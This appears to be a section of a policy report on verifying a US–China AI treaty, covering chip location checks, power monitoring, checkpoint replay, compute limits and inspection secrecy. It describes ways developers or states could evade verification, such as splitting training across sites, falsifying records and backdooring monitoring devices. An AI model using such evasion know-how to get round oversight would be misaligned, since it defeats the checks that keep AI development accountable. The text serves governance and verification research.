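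A chip can help prove its location by answering a signal from a computer at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. A slow answer proves little, because the network may just be busy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses this method for detecting smuggled chips, along with video inspections of data centres. It suggests using export enforcement to test methods that a later treaty could adopt. China may be reluctant to trust a system that Washington first built to enforce export controls.

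**Measuring power.** A training site draws a large, steady supply of electricity, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But steady use doesn't prove that a site trains AI, because cryptocurrency mines can also draw power steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors can use power records to list places to visit, provided the electricity companies cooperate and the sites don't generate their own power.

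Once inspectors know about a data centre, they have to find out what it has computed. A developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, along with the data and code used in between. Inspectors would repeat the training from a random sample of intervals on a computer both sides trust, and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, repeating 60 would expose at least one false record about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors would have to distinguish small variations from fraud.

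A developer could also keep honest records of one project while secretly running another on the same chips. Inspectors would therefore compare the declared work with the amount of computing estimated from power meters. If the records accounted for only 70 percent of it, the developer would have to explain the other 30 percent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the related problem of keeping a reliable record of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips when neither country trusts the other's processors.

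### What would a treaty limit?

The most detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The United States and China would lead its governing council and try to bring in every other country. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

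The limit of 10²⁴ operations is only a quarter of what R1 needed. In the example, 290 chips could exceed it in 100 days, and satellites would not detect them. Scher and colleagues therefore rely mainly on controlling the chips. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed in the example, 16 chips would take 18 days to do 10²² operations but almost five years to reach the limit.

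Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals with higher limits, including one that would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations and two that would ban runs above 10²⁷. A ban at 10²⁷ would be much easier to check, because anyone breaking it would need hundreds of thousands of chips. But it would let developers train models with 1,000 times as much computation as Scher and colleagues would allow. Negotiators would have to choose between a higher limit that they could check fairly well and a lower one that would prevent more of the dangerous models.

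Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, delay useful technology and risk exposing secrets. They also say that neither government has the will to sign it, which is still true in late 2026. They propose to build up to the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so the first steps would resemble what supporters of much weaker agreements want.

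### Would better algorithms defeat the limit?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts in two years, and satellites would probably miss a data center that small. In four years it would take about 360 chips. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

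Distillation makes the problem worse, because it lets a developer skip some of the work of developing a model. Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations, which should catch some distillation. But 29 chips could exceed that limit in 100 days. A ban on training also wouldn't remove models that already exist, including those that can find flaws in software.

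Their answer is to restrict research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors could also examine the medium-sized training runs the treaty allows, since a new method in one of these runs would suggest forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such rules, but leaves open which research the rules should cover.

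The restrictions on research are the weakest part of the proposal. A mathematician can work on an idea at home, without a data centre. The same insight might improve a medical model and a forbidden one, so the line between permitted and forbidden research would be hard to draw and easy to abuse. Yet without these restrictions, the limit on computation would have to fall every year as algorithms improved, until inspectors had to search for ordinary computers. A limit on computation alone would therefore delay development by a few years rather than halt it permanently.

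Cheaters could also spread a training run over many sites, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns could make verification much harder. The 29,000 chips in the example could be split among 29 buildings, each drawing 1.4 megawatts. Slow connections between the buildings would waste some of the computing power, but researchers are working to reduce that waste for ordinary commercial reasons.

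### Would inspections expose secrets?

An inspector who checks a data centre could learn how a company trains its models or where its security is weak. After the disputes over distillation, American companies would be very reluctant to let Chinese inspectors in.

Negotiators have dealt with this problem before by limiting what inspectors can see. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. For AI, a sealed device could examine the records inside the data centre and report only whether they matched the declaration. Engineers from both countries would have to inspect the device first, because either side might hide a backdoor in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find faults.

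Such a device would have to be extremely reliable, since a single leak could give away a whole model. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate power. If the devices that monitor chips could also switch them off, whoever controlled the devices could shut down another country's AI. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Could cheating pay before anyone finds out?

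A violation matters less if the other side can discover it and respond before the cheater benefits. Suppose inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of finding a hidden site. They would have about a 50 percent chance of catching a 100-day training run before it finished. If the cheater instead used a third of the chips for 300 days, the inspectors' chance would rise to about 89 percent. Even if the smaller site cut the monthly chance to 10 percent, they would still have a 65 percent chance of catching the run. Slow cheating is therefore often riskier, unless the site is small enough to be almost invisible.

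These figures leave out construction, which can take longer than the training itself and gives inspectors more time. But a country could expel the inspectors and use its existing data centres for a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They write that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to recover. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models, and they rely instead on other countries responding quickly.

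Such a response might not come. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with diplomacy and sanctions, then disrupting the project if necessary. The United States could hardly disrupt a Chinese project without risking war. Cheating is most tempting if a short lead could decide the contest, as in the most dangerous of the race models. A limit is easier to keep when both governments believe that a secret project would gain them little or that they might lose control of the AI it produced.

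### What is feasible now?

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres at once if both governments agreed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes many people and can't watch a site continuously. The highest level of assurance, with continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, is not yet possible. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but that cheaters could probably get around verification devices in and around chips until engineers solve several hard problems.

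| Form of cooperation | Feasible now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in parallel | Yes | Care over the most sensitive tests |
| Common definition of an incident and a yearly review | Yes | A list of examples, and officials who meet even in bad years |
| Joint research on verification | Yes | Money and a place to try the devices |
| Inspection of declared data centres | Technically | Consent from both governments |
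| Ban on runs above about 10²⁷ operations | Partly | Access for inspectors and a better count of chips |
| Proof of what chips computed, without exposing secrets | No | Reliable taps, sensors and chip security |
| Ban on runs above about 10²⁴ operations | No | A way to find a few hundred hidden chips |
| Limits on research | No | A clear definition, and some way to detect work that needs few chips |

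No single new device would make the strictest limits checkable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods and a way a country could evade each one, so a treaty would have to combine several. Even without agreeing to any limit, the two governments could prepare by installing taps and power meters on a small group of chips, letting each side's engineers try to cheat, and measuring how often the other side catches them.
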